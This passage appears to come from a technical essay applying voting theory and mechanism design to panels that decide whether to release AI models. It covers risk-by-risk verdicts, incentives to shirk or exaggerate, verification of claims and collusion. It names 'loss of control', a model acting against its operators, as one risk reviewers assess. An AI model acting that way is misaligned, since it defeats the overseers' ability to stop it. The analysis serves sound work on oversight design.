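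This guarantee is no worse than the best that a deterministic rule can achieve without a prediction, which is a ratio of 2, but the prediction reduces the reviewers' influence. If four of them want no release, one wants general release and the prediction is 4, the panel releases the model to everybody. The total distance is then four times the minimum, which the median would have achieved. One corrupted reviewer is also enough to make the panel adopt a bad prediction.

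To protect against extreme reports, a designer might leave out one or more extreme participants when measuring the cost. Deligkas and colleagues show that even if only one is left out, no strategyproof rule can use a prediction to achieve a ratio below 2 for the worst-off of the others without risking an unlimited ratio when the prediction is wrong.

The panel can give up some performance under good predictions for more protection against bad ones by using Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery with probability q and MinMaxP otherwise. The ratio is then 1 + q/2 when the prediction is right and at most 2 − q/2 when it is wrong. At q = 0.5, these are 1.25 and 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the lottery alone. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (Walsh, 2025) also presents rules with adjustable parameters that make this tradeoff.

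Predictions can also help when voters choose among themselves, for example when several AI systems select one of their number to serve as a reviewer. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) studies rules under which nobody's vote affects their own chance of selection. When each participant nominates one other, the best earlier lotteries guarantee a winner with, on average, about two thirds as many nominations as the most popular participant. A new rule guarantees a winner with as many nominations as the most popular participant if it is given a correct prediction of who that is, but only half as many if the prediction is wrong.

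### When every reviewer is wrong

In all of these results, a prediction is correct if it matches what the participants want, but a release level can match the reviewers' wishes perfectly and still be unsafe. Suppose all five reviewers rely on a test suite that misses a danger, and all prefer general release. Every quota then leads to level 4, which is zero distance from everyone's preferred level. The public gets a dangerous model even though no reviewer is corrupt or has anything to gain by lying.

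Correlated errors also weaken the figures for corrupted reviewers, since one corrupted approval could then let through far more than 8.4% of unsafe models.

A fixed ceiling at level 3 prevents any combination of mistaken or corrupted votes from giving the public access to the riskiest functions. It does not protect against dangers already present at level 3.

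## Combining verdicts on several separate risks

Because a model can be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another, a developer might ask its reviewers separately about cyber misuse, biological misuse, and loss of control, in which the model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The model is fit for release only if it passes all three. The panel can vote on each risk and release the model if it passes every vote, or each reviewer can weigh the three risks privately and vote once on release. These two methods sometimes lead to opposite decisions.

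### Three passes and a unanimous refusal

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority, and each finds a different problem.

| Reviewer | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refuse |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refuse |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

Two of the three reviewers accept each risk, so voting risk by risk releases a model that all three would refuse. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern among three employees deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three employees reject the plan. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal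 paradox.

A panel of five that decides each risk by majority vote can also approve a model that all five reviewers would refuse. Suppose A and B fail the model on cyber misuse, C and D fail it on biological misuse, and E fails it on loss of control. Each risk still gets at least three passes, so the model is approved. If each risk needs four passes, it can have at most one fail, so a model approved on all three risks can have at most three reviewers against it, which is still a majority of the panel.

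Which answer is right depends on the error rates for each risk. Suppose an unsafe model has exactly one of the three dangers, each equally likely, and reviewers err independently on every risk. Each reviewer passes a risk with probability 0.965 if the danger is absent and 0.322 if it is present. A reviewer therefore approves a safe model with probability 0.965³ ≈ 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.322 × 0.965² ≈ 0.3, as in the rest of the example. A pass is 3 times as likely when the danger is absent, and a fail is about 20 times as likely when it is present. Two passes and one fail on every risk are therefore about 20 / 3² ≈ 2.2 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. The three reviewers are right to refuse, even ignoring the greater harm of a false release.

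### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer way of counting would not remove the conflict. List and Pettit consider rules that turn each person's judgements on connected questions into a set of group judgements. They ask that the group answer every question, never contradict itself and accept whatever follows from its answers. They prove that no rule can always do this while meeting three conditions:

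- it works for every combination of views, provided that each person's own views are complete and consistent (universal domain);
- it counts everyone's judgements equally (anonymity);
- it treats all statements alike, so that the same pattern of support always leads to the same verdict (systematicity).

To prove the result for three reviewers and two risks, suppose reviewer A passes the model on both risks, B only on cyber misuse and C only on biological misuse. Three statements then have exactly two supporters each: "it passes on cyber", "it passes on biology" and "we should refuse it". Under the second and third conditions, the panel must accept all three statements or none. It therefore either refuses a model that it has passed on both risks or releases one that it has failed on both.

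Any panel therefore has to give something up. If it votes risk by risk, it gives up systematicity, because it works out the release decision from the other verdicts instead of voting on it. If it votes only on release, it reaches no verdict on the individual risks, so the developer doesn't learn what to fix. If it lets one person settle the conflicts, it gives up anonymity.

The panel could also require more votes for every verdict, whether pass, fail, release or refuse. List and Pettit report that with k questions, the verdicts can't contradict each other if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With three risks and the release decision, there are four questions, so a panel of five would need four votes for any verdict. But this rule can leave some questions undecided. If three reviewers each fail the model on a different risk and two pass it on everything, the model passes on every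 risk by four votes to one, but release has only two votes for and three against. The panel still has to decide whether to release the model because it passed on all three risks or treat an undecided question as a refusal.

The conflict also disappears if reviewers can be ordered from lenient to strict so that, on each question, everyone on one side of some point votes one way and everyone else votes the other. With an odd number of reviewers, the majority verdicts then match those of the middle reviewer, which are consistent. Reviewers who differ only in strictness might line up this way, but specialists who find different dangers won't.

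Later work has tested how much the result depends on the logic that connects the statements. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts that majority voting becomes consistent under some non-classical logics, while a similar impossibility holds under others. This doesn't help a panel that reasons in the ordinary way about whether a model passes on all three risks.

### When reviewers care about each verdict separately

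Whether reviewers will vote honestly on each risk depends on their preferences. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) study voters who must choose a subset of some objects, such as which candidates to admit to a club. In voting by committees, each object has its own list of winning coalitions, groups whose support is enough to choose it, and adding a supporter to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Suppose preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants one object doesn't depend on which others the group chooses. Barberà and colleagues prove that voting by committees then gives the only strategyproof rules under which voters can bring about any subset.

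For a safety panel, the objects could be functions of the model. A pass on cyber misuse would switch on its hacking tools, a pass on biological misuse would switch on its laboratory advice, and a pass on loss of control would let it work unsupervised. A reviewer's vote on each risk can affect only the corresponding function, so she does best to vote honestly, as under any approval quota.

Within this family, the designer can choose a different rule for each field. Biology could require four passes and cyber only three, or every winning coalition for biology could be required to include the biology specialist, which gives her a veto in that field alone. Reviewers with no expertise in a field need not have a vote on it. Unlike the quotas for release levels, the quotas for different fields don't have to rise in any order.

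Separability fails when a reviewer's judgement of one risk depends on whether another is present. She may accept a model that has hacking tools, or one that works unsupervised, but not a model with both features. Her best vote on unsupervised work then depends on whether the hacking tools will be approved, so she has no ballot that is best regardless of how the others vote.

### Voting on how a model answers

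*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* applies voting of this kind to AI systems. The people affected by a model vote on deployment queries, which are choices between two responses that the model will face in use. For each query $z$, a rule turns the votes into a number $f_z$ between −1 (always give the second response) and 1 (always give the first). A further vote for the first response can never lower $f_z$, and the model follows a unanimous vote. Participant $i$'s benefit, compared with a model that picks responses at random, is

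$$U_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z q_z\, f_z\, v_{i,z}$$

where $q_z$ is how often the query comes up and $v_{i,z}$ is how much more she values the first response than the second. Her vote on a query affects only that query's term in the sum, so she does best to vote for the response she prefers. The paper's theorem is that every such rule is strategyproof and, when all participants have the same preferences, chooses what is best by those preferences.

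The theorem assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the responses, and that the designer knows which queries will come up and how often. The paper acknowledges that either assumption may fail in practice. Honest voting can also mean losing some of the possible benefit. One rule in the family answers as a randomly drawn participant would, and in the worst case it achieves almost none of that benefit, because a majority with weak preferences outvotes a few people with strong ones. The loss was limited in four datasets of real human choices, including choices about kidney allocation and language model responses.

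In this setting, the model can answer one query as the majority wants and another as it does not, and the benefits add up. A release depends on all three risk verdicts together, so a vote on biological misuse can also decide whether the public gets the hacking tools. This difference matters for the proof. The participants also vote for what they want, while reviewers are supposed to report what they found. Finally, a split vote can produce a model that gives each response half the time, which has no sensible equivalent for a release.

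### When reviewers care only about the release

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, examine the case where people care about the conclusion but not the verdicts that lead to it. Suppose A wants only to stop the release. If all three reviewers are honest, the model passes on every risk. But if A also fails it on biological misuse, she and B form a majority, and the panel refuses the model. She could instead fail it on loss of control, where she and C would form a majority. A doesn't need to know what the others found, because failing the model on all three risks is never worse for her than an honest ballot.

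If B and C reason in the same way, the vote on every risk is three to none against the model, and all three reviewers get the refusal they want. But the record then shows three unanimous findings of danger, although only one reviewer saw each danger. A developer who trusted the record would not know which findings to take seriously.

Dietrich and List prove that when reviewers care only about the final decision, majority voting on each risk leads to the same decision as majority voting on the release itself. A reviewer who wants refusal fails the model on every risk, and one who wants release passes it on every risk, so the vote on each risk splits the same way as a vote on the release would. The argument also works for other quotas, if the same quota applies to every risk and to the release.

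If reviewers instead care about getting each risk verdict right, voting risk by risk is strategyproof. Dietrich and List suggest that reviewers are more likely to care about this when the separate verdicts have consequences of their own, such as setting precedents. A designer can create such consequences by publishing the verdicts, or by using them to decide which safeguards the developer must add. But a reviewer who thinks a release would be catastrophic will probably care more about stopping it than about getting each verdict right.

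Dietrich and List also prove a result like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a rule always gives a complete and consistent set of verdicts, and each verdict can go either way. If nobody can ever bring any verdict into line with her own view by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship. This result applies to panels that also vote on whether release should require passing all three risks. If that requirement is fixed beforehand, the result doesn't rule out requiring unanimity. All five reviewers pass the model on every risk exactly when all five approve its release, so voting on each risk and voting directly on release give the same outcome. A reviewer who wants refusal can secure it by honestly failing the model on one risk.

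### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the results for the five illustrative reviewers when they vote honestly.

| Rule | False releases | False refusals | Loss at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 on the release | 3.1% | 8.1% | 0.24 |
| 3-of-5 on each risk | 19% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 4-of-5 on each risk | 3.9% | 3.3% | 0.23 |
| 5-of-5 on each risk | 0.2% | 41% | 0.42 |

Majority voting on each risk is barely better than refusing every model. Requiring four of the five reviewers to pass the model on each risk cuts false releases by four fifths, and does slightly better overall than a vote on the release. If two reviewers raise false alarms about different risks, the model still gets four passes on each risk and is released, whereas a 4-of-5 vote on the release would refuse it. Separate votes still catch a real danger because reviewers who notice it tend to fail the model on the same risk.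 This advantage disappears if the reviewers care only about the release, because they then misreport their judgements and the results are the same as in the first row of the table.

Another remedy is to hold a final, binding vote on the release after the separate verdicts. If both stages use a 4-of-5 quota and reviewers vote according to their own findings, the final vote alone determines the outcome, because a model that four reviewers approve has at least four passes on each risk. The rates are again those in the first row. But a reviewer who wants refusal no longer needs to invent other dangers, because she can vote against release in the final vote, so the separate verdicts are more likely to be honest. She may still exaggerate to persuade her colleagues.

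Reviewers could also treat the separate tallies as evidence before they cast the final vote. With these error rates, the best rule releases a model with at most one fail on any risk and at most two in total. It passes 3.8% of unsafe models and refuses 3.6% of safe ones, which is hardly better than requiring four passes on each risk. It would also require some reviewers to approve a model they had failed.

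Under a specialist veto, a risk can't pass without its specialist's approval. Suppose A specialises in cyber misuse, B in biological misuse and C in loss of control. Each misses a danger in her own field only 10% of the time, and raises false alarms as often as anyone else.

| Rule for each risk | False releases | False refusals | Loss at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 13% | 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 3-of-5 with a specialist veto | 3.6% | 10% | 0.28 |
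| 4-of-5 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 0.13 |
| 4-of-5 with a specialist veto | 0.9% | 12% | 0.16 |

The veto makes a majority rule much safer, but it makes the 4-of-5 rule slightly worse. A specialist's fail is 26 times as likely when the danger is present as when it is absent. That would justify a veto over the whole release, which requires a factor of 16.2, but not a veto over a single risk, which requires about 49. The single-risk threshold is higher because only a third of unsafe models have the danger in the specialist's field, so κ for that risk alone is 5/3 instead of 5.

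Vetoes also do more damage when reviewers care only about whether the model is released. A biology specialist worried about loss of control can fail the model on biology and block it alone. If all three specialists voted this way under the majority rule, false releases would fall from 3.6% to 0.8%, but false refusals would rise from 10% to 27%. The designer can make this harder by requiring a written finding in the specialist's own field that another expert in it can check.

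## Getting careful work and honest evidence without paying for votes

A written finding that another expert can check is useful only if the reviewer did the work behind it. So far, we have assumed that every reviewer tests the model before voting. But testing may take weeks, each reviewer does that work alone, and it helps the panel only when her vote changes the decision. Since she is paid the same whether or not she tests the model, she may leave the work to her colleagues.

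### When it is worth looking

Suppose again that a false refusal causes a loss of 1 and a false release causes a loss of 20. The losses in this section are weighted by the chance that the model is safe or unsafe, so they are 0.8 times those in the earlier tables.

If all five reviewers investigate and vote on what they find, a 4-of-5 quota has an expected loss of 0.188. If reviewer E refuses without investigating, the model needs approval from all four of the others, and the expected loss rises to 0.308. If she approves without investigating, the model needs only three of the others, and the expected loss is 0.377. A reviewer who doesn't intend to investigate should therefore refuse. Compared with that refusal, E's investigation reduces the expected loss by 0.308 − 0.188 = 0.12, so if she bears the full loss, she investigates only if the effort is less of a burden to her than a loss of 0.12.

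The burden of a few weeks of testing is probably much smaller than an eighth of the harm from holding back a safe frontier model, so a reviewer who bore the full loss would nearly always do the work. But a reviewer actually bears only a small part of it. If she feels a hundredth of the loss, she investigates only if the burden is less than 0.0012 of that harm, although her work is worth 0.12 of it to everyone together. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, call this a free-rider problem, because evidence benefits the whole group while one member does the work of gathering it.

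The panel can also settle into a lazier pattern. Suppose D approves everything unread, E refuses everything unread, and A, B and C investigate. The model then needs approval from all three investigators, and the loss is 0.325. If D started investigating, the loss would fall by only 0.017. If E started, the loss would rise, because the model could then pass with her approval, D's automatic one and only two from A, B and C. If A, B or C stopped, the loss would rise by at least 0.187. If each member counts the effort of investigating as a loss of 0.1, nobody gains by changing alone, even though all five investigating would also be an equilibrium. To an outsider, this would look like an ordinary panel with one lenient member and one strict one.

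### Panel size and the quota

Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, study a designer who can't see which committee members have investigated. They prove that the rule that makes the best use of the evidence also gets everyone to investigate only if the last member's evidence is worth at least the effort she spends collecting it. The table applies this test to panels of different sizes whose reviewers bear the full loss.

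| Reviewers | Best quota | Loss if all investigate | All investigate if effort costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.325 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.308 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.188 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.135 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.135 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

The last column is uneven because quotas are whole numbers. A seventh reviewer adds almost nothing, so any of the seven could stop working with hardly any effect on the decision. If the burden of effort is 0.06, five is the largest panel in which everyone investigates.

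Li and Suen report a similar limit from Koriyama and Szentes (2007). In that model, every member collects evidence only up to a certain group size, and the best size is either that or one more. Making the group too large does relatively little harm, so a designer needn't worry much about one extra reviewer.

The quota matters as well as the committee's size. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) shows that requiring a large majority or unanimity to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds however hard the information is to acquire and whatever the voters prefer. For example, if each reviewer approved only 60% of safe models, a reviewer's four colleagues would all approve a safe model 13% of the time, compared with 66% in the running example. Under unanimity, a reviewer's careful approval would then seldom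 lead to a release.

A demanding quota needs accurate reviewers, but accuracy alone isn't enough. When four members of the illustrative panel vote on their evidence, the fifth should approve regardless of what she finds under unanimity rule, and refuse regardless under majority rule. She would have no reason to investigate under either quota, even if investigating took no effort, whereas a 4-of-5 quota gives her one.

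Another argument against extreme quotas comes from Bobkova's *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Committees*, in which voters can study either the objective quality of a proposal or how it suits them personally. The further the quota is from a simple majority, the less they learn about quality. On a safety panel, an outside evaluator might then study how a release would affect her own organisation instead of how dangerous the model is.

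Theorists disagree about who should sit on the panel. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2018) finds that under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee collects more information. Its ideal committee decides by unanimity. One moderately biased member has the decisive vote, and the others lean strongly the opposite way and provide information. But *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) concludes that one person should decide alone when members must collect costly information and a lobbyist also supplies evidence. Safety reviews closely resemble this case, because the developer supplies much of the evidence. However, a lone decision-maker would be the only person anyone had to pressure, so the result seems a better reason to set a strict standard for the developer's evidence than to abolish the panel.

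### Giving up some accuracy to motivate effort

A designer can sometimes get more work out of reviewers by committing to a rule that makes slightly worse use of their evidence. *A Theory of Conservatism* (Li, 2001) recommends deciding against the option the group favours beforehand unless the evidence for it is preponderant. A group that leans strongly towards one option has little reason to gather more evidence, and this rule partly offsets that leaning. Raising the standard of evidence slightly does almost no harm, because it changes only decisions on which the group was nearly indifferent.

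"Conservative" is a misleading word for a safety panel. At κ = 5, the panel favours refusal beforehand, so Li's remedy would be to release some models on slightly weaker evidence than the panel would otherwise demand. It would require stronger evidence for release only if the panel leaned towards release beforehand. Five yes-or-no votes don't allow a small shift, since the next quota down is 3-of-5, which more than triples the loss.

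Gerardi and Yariv find that the change can go in either direction, depending on how members are tempted to shirk. Suppose investigating is a burden of 0.15 to each reviewer, which is too much for the plain 4-of-5 quota to keep everyone working. The designer could announce that the panel will release every model with five approvals but refuse 9% of those with exactly four, chosen at random. A reviewer who votes to refuse without investigating now risks blocking a model that the other four approve. This raises the value of investigating to just over 0.15, so she investigates. The loss rises from 0.188 to 0.202, well below the lazy panel's 0.325.

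With six reviewers and a 5-of-6 quota, reviewers are tempted to approve without reading. The most efficient remedy would be to release a few models with only four approvals, but few designers would accept that. A lottery that can only block models is easier to defend, though the designer still has to enforce its results. Exactly four approvals favour safety by a factor of 11.6, so whenever the lottery blocks such a model, everyone on the panel would prefer to ignore the result.

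None of this would be necessary if the designer could see who had worked. Gerardi and Yariv note that she could then prevent shirking by threatening to make the wrong decision whenever anyone shirked. Deliberately releasing a model because a reviewer was lazy would be absurd, but a designer can require test logs with every vote, refuse to count a vote that comes without them, and call in an alternate. Seeded cases also reveal reviewers who refuse or approve everything. *A Capture Theory of Committees* finds that making members justify approvals with an onerous report also makes bribery more expensive.

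### Asking one reviewer at a time

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, find that when members all want the same thing, the best procedure is to consult them one at a time in random order, without telling them their place in the order or what the others reported.

The illustrative panel shows why secrecy helps. The designer can stop at the second refusal or the fourth approval, which saves some reviews without changing any 4-of-5 decision. Reviewers are then asked only while the decision is still open, so if a reviewer is asked, her work is more likely to matter.

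| What the reviewer knows | Investigates if effort costs less than |
|---|---|
| She is first or second | 0.12 |
| She is third | 0.13 |
| She is fourth | 0.15 |
| She is fifth | 0.48 |
| Only that the designer has asked her | 0.15 |

The fifth reviewer is consulted only after three approvals and one refusal, so her vote decides the outcome. Suppose the effort of investigating lowers a reviewer's utility by 0.14. If reviewers knew their position in the order, any one of the first three would do better to refuse without investigating, given that the others investigate. If they don't know, each has to allow for the chance that she is last, which makes investigating worthwhile when the others do it too. Hiding the order achieves about as much as the lottery, without refusing any extra models.

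Among rules of this kind that always follow the evidence, the best one requires less certainty to stop collecting reports as more of them come in. Gershkov and Szentes find that when reviewing takes very little effort, a rule that sometimes departs from the evidence does even better.

Secrecy fits the earlier advice that reviewers write up their findings before seeing anyone else's. But if the panel then wants to discuss those findings, it has to consult everyone it wants in the discussion, which loses much of the saving.

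### Checking claims instead of paying for them

Reviewers who have done the work may still exaggerate what they found. Earlier, five reviewers who scored a release from −10 to +10 all had reason to give extreme scores, so the result was just a majority vote. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) show that a decision-maker who can check people's evidence can take its strength into account without payments. Checking costs money, but reviewers neither receive nor pay any of it.

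In their model, each participant has evidence of strength $t_i$, which is positive if it favours the new policy and negative if it favours the status quo. The decision-maker wants to adopt the policy when the total is positive, and can learn a participant's true $t_i$ at a cost. Suppose the designer of a safety panel can check any claim, at a cost of 1, by having an independent team rerun the tests. Suppose also that the designer has given a plain vote a weight of 2 in either direction.

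| Strength of evidence | What the reviewer submits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Below −3 | Refusal with a specific claim | $t_i + 1$ |
| −3 to 0 | Plain refusal | −2 |
| 0 to 3 | Plain approval | +2 |
| Above 3 | Approval with a specific claim | $t_i - 1$ |

The panel releases the model if the weights add up to more than zero. It checks a reviewer's claim only if the claim is decisive, meaning that a plain vote from that reviewer would have led to the opposite decision.

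Suppose A, B, C and D cast plain approvals, for a total of 8. E has made the model write a working attack on a power grid, which is evidence of strength −12. If she cast a plain refusal, the total would be +6 and the model would be deployed. With her claim, the total is 8 − 11 = −3, so the panel would refuse. Her claim is decisive, so the other team reruns her test, and if it confirms the attack, the refusal stands.

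Now suppose E has only a vague worry of strength −2 but claims −12. The check exposes the lie, and as a penalty the panel releases the model. It would also have released the model if she had honestly cast a plain refusal, so she gains nothing by lying. If her true evidence were −10, an honest claim would have stopped the release, but exaggerating would have led the panel to release the model. A claim that isn't decisive doesn't change the outcome, so nobody needs to check it. A reviewer therefore never gains by lying, as long as the others are honest.

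The rule departs from the evidence in two ways to reduce the number of checks. First, it deducts the cost of checking from each claim. If E's evidence were −8.5, acting on it would improve the decision by 0.5 but require a check costing 1, so the panel releases the model. Second, it gives everyone with weak evidence the same weight. A reviewer with almost nothing to report then has more influence than her evidence justifies, so she is less tempted to invent stronger evidence. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that, with suitable weights, a rule of this form is the best available to the decision-maker.

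For a safety panel, the most worrying gap is collusion. Suppose A, B and C cast plain approvals, which total +6, while D and E have weak objections. If D and E honestly cast plain refusals, the total is +2 and the panel releases the model. If they each claim −11 instead, the total is −16 and the panel blocks the release. Replacing either claim with a plain refusal would still leave −7, so neither claim is decisive and neither gets checked. Two reviewers who want a release can collude in the same way, which is worse. The designer could close the gap by checking every claim that favours release and a random sample of the others.

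A check may also expose a false claim only with probability $p$ and otherwise appear to confirm it. Erlanson and Kleiner show that a strong claim can then succeed at most $1/(1-p)$ times as often as a plain vote, because a larger advantage would make lying worthwhile even if the panel checked every claim. If a plain refusal succeeds 20% of the time and checks catch half of all lies, even the gravest true finding can succeed at most 40% of the time. If checks catch three quarters of lies, the limit rises to 80%. It would be better to spend money on reliable checks than to adopt a rule that sometimes has to disregard a real danger. The panel must also check some claims that aren't decisive, since a liar would otherwise risk nothing.

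The model assumes that reviewers' evidence is independent and that one reviewer's evidence doesn't change what another wants, which fits poorly when they all want to avoid a disaster. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that strong claims may need fewer checks in that case, and that letting reviewers abstain would help. Because the rule works by making lies pointless, the designer has to keep paying for checks that never catch anyone. After a few years of clean results, a developer might well stop the checks to save money.

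Checking a reviewer's whole report may not be necessary. *Divide and Confer* (2025) cites a result by Carroll and Egorov (2019) that verifying a single dimension of someone's information can be enough to extract all of it. A designer could apply this by rerunning one test from a long report, as long as the reviewer can't predict which one. But none of these schemes checks plain votes, so a reviewer who has done no work can still cast one.

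### Linking many decisions

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to limit how often people can report strong preferences. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) considers people who face many similar, independent decisions. Each person may report each kind of preference only as often as it is expected to occur. Using a strong report on one decision leaves one fewer for the others, so people do best to save them for the decisions they do care strongly about. As the number of decisions grows, the outcomes approach those that honest reports would give. Kikuchi and Koriyama's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers a single decision.

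*Storable Votes* (Casella, 2005) offers a simpler version. A committee meets repeatedly, and each member gets one vote per meeting, which she can use or save. Suppose a panel decides by simple majority, and D and E object mildly to one model and strongly to the next. They save their votes the first time, then cast two each against the second model and defeat A, B and C by four votes to three. With ordinary votes, they would have lost both times.

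In safety review, a reviewer may have used up her strong objections before a dangerous model arrives. Suppose a panel expects 20 models a year, and each reviewer may lodge four strong objections because a fifth of models are expected to be unsafe. If each model is independently unsafe with probability 0.2, more than four will be unsafe in 37% of years, and even a reviewer who never made a mistake would run out. Over many decisions the shortfall becomes small as a share of the total, which is enough for Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem, but one unsafe release may be a catastrophe. The expected share may also be wrong, since newer models tend to be more capable than those it was based on. A developer who knew the limit could also submit several mildly worrying models first to use up the objections.

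Saving votes is risky too. If release requires 80% of the votes cast, and D and E save theirs on a model that A, B and C approve, the model passes with 100%. If release instead required approval from four of the five reviewers, D and E's refusals would have stopped it.

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) studies a related trick under voting rules that account for each voter's satisfaction with earlier decisions. A voter can withhold support from an option that will win without her, so that the rule counts her as dissatisfied and favours her later. For a large class of these rules, working out whether the trick is possible is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. This difficulty offers little protection when a panel of five is deciding about a few models.

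A designer should therefore give each reviewer a full vote on every model and ration only things that can safely run out. For example, each reviewer might be allowed to demand five extra investigations a year. She would save them for the models that worried her most, and if she used them up, she could still refuse a model. Linking also suits AI reviewers that judge thousands of similar items, where no single judgement matters much.

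### Letting reviewers assess each other

Reviewers are often the only people who can tell whether a colleague's tests were any good. A designer could use their assessments to choose who leads the next review or who stays on the panel. But people who are both judges and candidates have a reason to rank their competitors low, as *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) points out about academic peer review.

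The standard remedy is an impartial rule, which *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines as one where the scores a participant gives don't affect her own chance of selection. The simplest such rule divides the reviewers into groups. Suppose the designer wants to reappoint two of the five. She puts A and B in one group and C, D and E in the other, has each group score the other's members, and reappoints the top scorer from each. E can't help herself by marking A down, because they aren't competing for the same place. The drawback is that if C and D are the two best reviewers, one of them loses her place to A or B.

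Impartial scoring can still produce poor scores. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports Merrifield and Saari's (2009) worry that applicants who judge each other's proposals will favour conservative, mediocre work. It also cites an analysis of a US National Science Foundation trial, which argued that the process favoured uncontroversial proposals and that even two colluding applicants could do significant harm. On a safety panel, the same tendency would penalise a reviewer who sees a danger that her colleagues missed. In the illustrative panel of five, when a reviewer rightly refuses an unsafe model, at least three of the other four approve it 8.4% of the time. Her work is most valuable in these cases, and agreement with her colleagues is the worst measure of it. Reviewers should therefore score each other's methods and test logs before they know the verdicts.

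The people who check claims also need to be independent. If the team that reruns E's test wants the model released, it can falsely report that the attack failed, and Erlanson and Kleiner's rule will then penalise an honest reviewer.

Reviewers can also gain from a decision if it brings them later work. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) studies a client who consults several experts and hires one to carry out that expert's own recommendation. When the experts think the client is overconfident in her own information, they may slant their advice towards what she already believes to get the job. Consulting enough experts removes the problem in Shen's model, but it is simpler for a safety panel to bar reviewers from follow-up work on the models they review. Otherwise, a firm that hopes to be hired for a launch has a reason to approve it, and a firm that sells safeguards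 has a reason to find dangers.

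## When reviewers do not want what the rule assumes

A reviewing firm that hopes for a contract from the launch wants something other than a safe decision, and the guarantees for quotas and medians don't cover every such motive. Some reviewers may prefer either extreme to a compromise, or change their minds when they hear a colleague's findings. Others may fear blame or need the developer's goodwill. Each of these departures from the rule's assumptions is partly visible in the votes, and the designer can limit most of them by changing the rule or the panel.

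### All or nothing

Suppose A thinks everybody should have the model, so that defenders get it as well as attackers. Failing that, she would rather nobody had it, because a partial release would give a few organisations an advantage. Her preferences have two peaks, at levels 4 and 0.

The other four report 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the panel uses a 4-of-5 quota. If A honestly reports 4, the fourth-highest report is 2, so the panel releases the model at level 2. If she reports 0, the outcome is level 0, which she prefers. The damage is limited because A can only move the outcome between 0 and 2, the two lowest of the other reports. Honesty is still the best strategy for each of the other four, since the proof for each reviewer depends only on her own preferences.

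*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (2026) proves that the rules that choose the lowest or the highest report are all strategyproof only if every preference the voters might have is single-peaked. If even one possible preference is not, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under at least one of these rules.

Rules do differ in how much a reviewer must know before she can lie without risk. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* counts how many other reports a voter needs to see before some lie could help her and could not hurt her. For a rule in Moulin's family, the number is

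$$1 + \min(\ell, r)$$

where $\ell$ and $r$ are the numbers of phantom votes at the bottom and top of the scale. With five reviewers, this is one report under unanimity, two under a 4-of-5 quota and three under the median.

The example shows why A needs to know two of the other reports. If she knows only that E reported 0, lying is risky, because the other three might all have reported 4, and an honest vote would then get her general release. Once she also knows that D reported 2, the panel cannot go above level 2, so reporting 0 can't leave her worse off.

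Three is also the most that five voters can achieve under any rule that uses only their favourites, treats them alike, follows a unanimous vote and keeps the winner when somebody switches to it. The median is the only rule in Moulin's family that reaches this limit when the number of voters is odd. Quotas that rise with the level can lower the number. It is two if the panel requires three approvals for levels 1 and 2 and four for anything public. It is one if the panel requires all five for general release, because a single reviewer who reports a level below 4 can then block it.

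A reviewer may also lie because she can easily see the benefit. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) defines a profitable lie as obvious if it improves either the best or the worst outcome that could follow from her report. Under unanimity, A can see that reporting 0 guarantees level 0, while reporting 4 might lead to a partial release. By the paper's theorem, unanimity has obvious manipulations if reviewers can have any preferences, but the median and the 4-of-5 quota do not. Unanimity could make it easy to see that honesty is safe when preferences have a single peak, but this advantage is reversed when they have two, because reviewers can then easily see the benefit of lying.

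A reviewer like A seldom votes for a middle level, and she may vote for no release even when her findings support general release. Keeping ballots sealed makes lying riskier for her. If several reviewers have preferences like hers, the designer can limit the ballot to two options. Approval quotas are then strategyproof whatever the reviewers prefer, but the panel can no longer compromise on a middle level.

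### When a colleague's findings would change a reviewer's mind

The median's guarantee also fails when reviewers vote before learning what the others found. Suppose all five have the same aims and each has either good or bad evidence, as before. They use the benefits and harms in the earlier table of release levels and weight each unit of harm by 20 times the probability that the model is unsafe.

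| Evidence known | Probability that the model is unsafe | Weight on harm | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own, good | 8% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Her own, bad | 64% | 12.7 | 2 |
| Three good, two bad | 31% | 6.2 | 3 |
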